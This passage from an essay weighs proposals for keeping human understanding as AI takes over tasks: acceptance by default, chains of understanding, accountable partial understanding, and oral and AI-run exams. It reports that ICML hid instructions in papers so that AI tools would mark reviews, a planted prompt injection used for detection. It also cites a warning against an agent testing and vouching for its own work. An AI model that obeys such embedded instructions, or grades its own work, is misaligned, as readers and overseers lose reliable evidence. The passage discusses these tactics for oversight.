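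Lange thinks few current systems qualify. The closest are narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests and that doctors can second-guess. Lange argues that watching for exceptions will maintain experts' skills. But a doctor who rightly accepts 99 readings out of 100 gets little practice at spotting the wrong one, which is the problem Bainbridge described in power plants. She may also not know why the 99 were right, so this approach protects her from false beliefs better than it preserves her understanding.

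*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) imagines AI that carries out every task perfectly but has no authority to choose the goals. Even then, institutions would need a "usable chain of understanding". Suppose a council's AI system refuses a man a disabled parking permit because he can walk 60 metres. Someone must be able to tell him the reason, any exceptions and how to appeal. Someone must also be independent enough to challenge the system, and the man must have the right to request both the explanation and the challenge. The chain breaks if the clerk and the software team each assume that the other understands the decision.

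Yao thinks such a chain is necessary only when the matter is important, people treat the output as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or have the decision changed. For example, a letter refusing someone benefits needs one, but a suggested word in a casual text message doesn't.

Yao proposes that before an institution introduces an AI system, it ask what people will stop learning if the system works. The institution would write a short statement of what is changing, who is responsible, which ability the old way of working built or demonstrated, and who needs that ability. The statement would also cover how people will keep exercising the ability and what would trigger a review. This could catch gradual losses that are hard to notice when looking at one task at a time. Yao expects understanding to disappear through a series of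 individually sensible decisions, such as a teacher's decision to use AI to write feedback because the class is too large.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, takes it for granted that nobody will fully understand modern software, especially when AI agents write and change it. One example is an update to an automated insulin system that people made with AI's help. The engineers, doctors, patients and regulators each understand part of it. Dykstra sets six conditions for making that safe enough to rely on:

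- People state what their understanding covers and what it assumes.
- They support their claims with evidence that others can inspect.
- A particular person or role is responsible for each claim or decision.
- They record what remains unknown.
- Each person gets information in a form they can act on.
- They revise all this when the system changes.

An engineer might record that the team had tested the update against known attacks but not with an older glucose sensor. Someone would then have to decide whether to release it anyway. Dykstra also warns against letting the agent that wrote the update write the tests, summarise the results and declare them sufficient, because the agent would then be the only source of evidence for its own work.

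| Approach | What individuals do | What institutions do | What AI developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part test | Defend their questions, methods and conclusions without AI | Examine understanding, reward mentoring and pay for explanations | Release results openly, in a form that others can check |
| Acceptance by default | Accept proven systems but watch for the four exceptions | Keep auditing reliability and let experts overrule the system | Show lasting accuracy in a defined field and report likely errors |
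| Chain of understanding | Ask for reasons and challenge decisions | Provide explanations, appeals and chances to practise | Build tools that support people's judgement and don't replace it |
| Accountable partial understanding | Take responsibility for a defined part | Set the agent's limits in advance and record what is unknown | Keep evidence separate from the agent and make it possible to step in |

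A patient who got a correct diagnosis from a proven system might have no complaint under Lange's approach, even if nobody could explain it. Yao would still want someone who could answer the patient's questions. Dykstra would accept some permanent gaps in understanding if people knew where the gaps were and who was responsible for them.

None of these proposals has been tried, and neither have Heidari and Mohseni's proposed test, labels and emergency exception. Dykstra calls accountable partial understanding a framework and "not a completed method", but suggests a way to test it. An auditor could change one component of a system and measure how long the organisation takes to notice that its old safety evidence no longer applies.

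Developers could also plan for understanding from the start. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) suggests letting people learn alongside the AI as it works, building a separate model to explain the results, and testing whether experts can pass on their knowledge. The paper applies these ideas only to two hypothetical cases.

### What can people check?

Heidari and Mohseni try to avoid rules about private AI use because nobody can see whether people follow them. Teachers have the same problem. According to *The Conversational Exam* (2026), simply telling unsupervised students not to use AI is ineffective. Future Campus reports in *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* that Australia's university regulator, TEQSA, considers it "all but impossible" to detect AI use in assessments with certainty. TEQSA's guidance, *Enacting assessment reform in a time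 of artificial intelligence* (2025), urges universities to redesign assessments so that students show what they understand, and not to rely mainly on detection.

Some rules can be partly enforced, however. ICML, a major AI research conference, rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken rules on AI use that they had agreed to (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers they sent out for review, prompting any AI system given a paper to leave telltale signs in the review (Library Learning Space, 2026). This can catch a reviewer who hands over the whole paper, but probably not one who describes it to a chatbot in their own words.

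The AI conferences ICML and ICLR have also tried rules about responsibility. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* let some reviewers use AI but held every reviewer responsible for the full content of their reviews. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI. Organisers can't easily check such disclosures, but they can ask a reviewer to explain a recommendation.

Oral examinations work on the same principle, because a student can use AI in secret all term but will still have to explain the work. The most consistent objection from teachers at a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) was that such examinations are hard to run for large classes. In one course with 628 students, 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving each student two five-minute examinations.

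AI might be able to do the examining. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a trial with 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students could use AI to write their programs. Each then sat alone in a recorded room, at a computer that blocked other software, and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about particular lines of their own code. An AI examiner made the questions easier or harder depending on the answers.

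The median score on automatic tests of the programs was 100 out of 100, so the scores hardly distinguished between students. On the last exercise, marks for explaining the code had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07), but correlated moderately with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). This fits the idea that good code no longer shows whether a student understands it.

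The results don't prove that the examination measured understanding. Sarne and colleagues didn't compare its marks with those of human examiners, and students who typed more tended to score higher, though this explained only part of the link between examination marks and grades. Students' marks in two examinations had a correlation of just 0.31, perhaps partly because the examinations were about different programs. All five appeals against the oral marks succeeded. Zhu and colleagues also warn that assessors can mistake rehearsed answers for understanding, which may become a bigger problem as students learn what an AI examiner tends to ask.

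AI use in the trial cost at most $1.37 per examination on average. Staff spent more than 130 hours on the trial, including about 80 hours building the system. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours to conduct the examinations, before any marking. The time savings would be larger next time because the system would already be built.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a smaller trial at New York University in which an AI system gave students oral exams. Sarne and colleagues report that the AI models marking the answers agreed poorly until they had consulted one another. Even then, only about 60% of their ratings were within a point of each other.

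People can also question the AI. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that an AI system record, for every important choice, what would have made it choose differently. Someone else then reads the record and predicts how changing one detail of the request would change the choice. To test the prediction, they give the same system the request with that detail changed, without showing it the record.

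Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the bad knee that it would have recommended exercise instead of surgery if she could still climb stairs. She could start a new conversation, change only that detail, and see whether it still recommends surgery. She should try this several times, because a chatbot's answers can vary by chance. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with personal projects and has not tested it in a controlled trial. Even if the chatbot changed its advice as it said it would, she would know only that her ability to climb stairs affected its recommendation, and she would still need to ask someone who understands knees whether it should.
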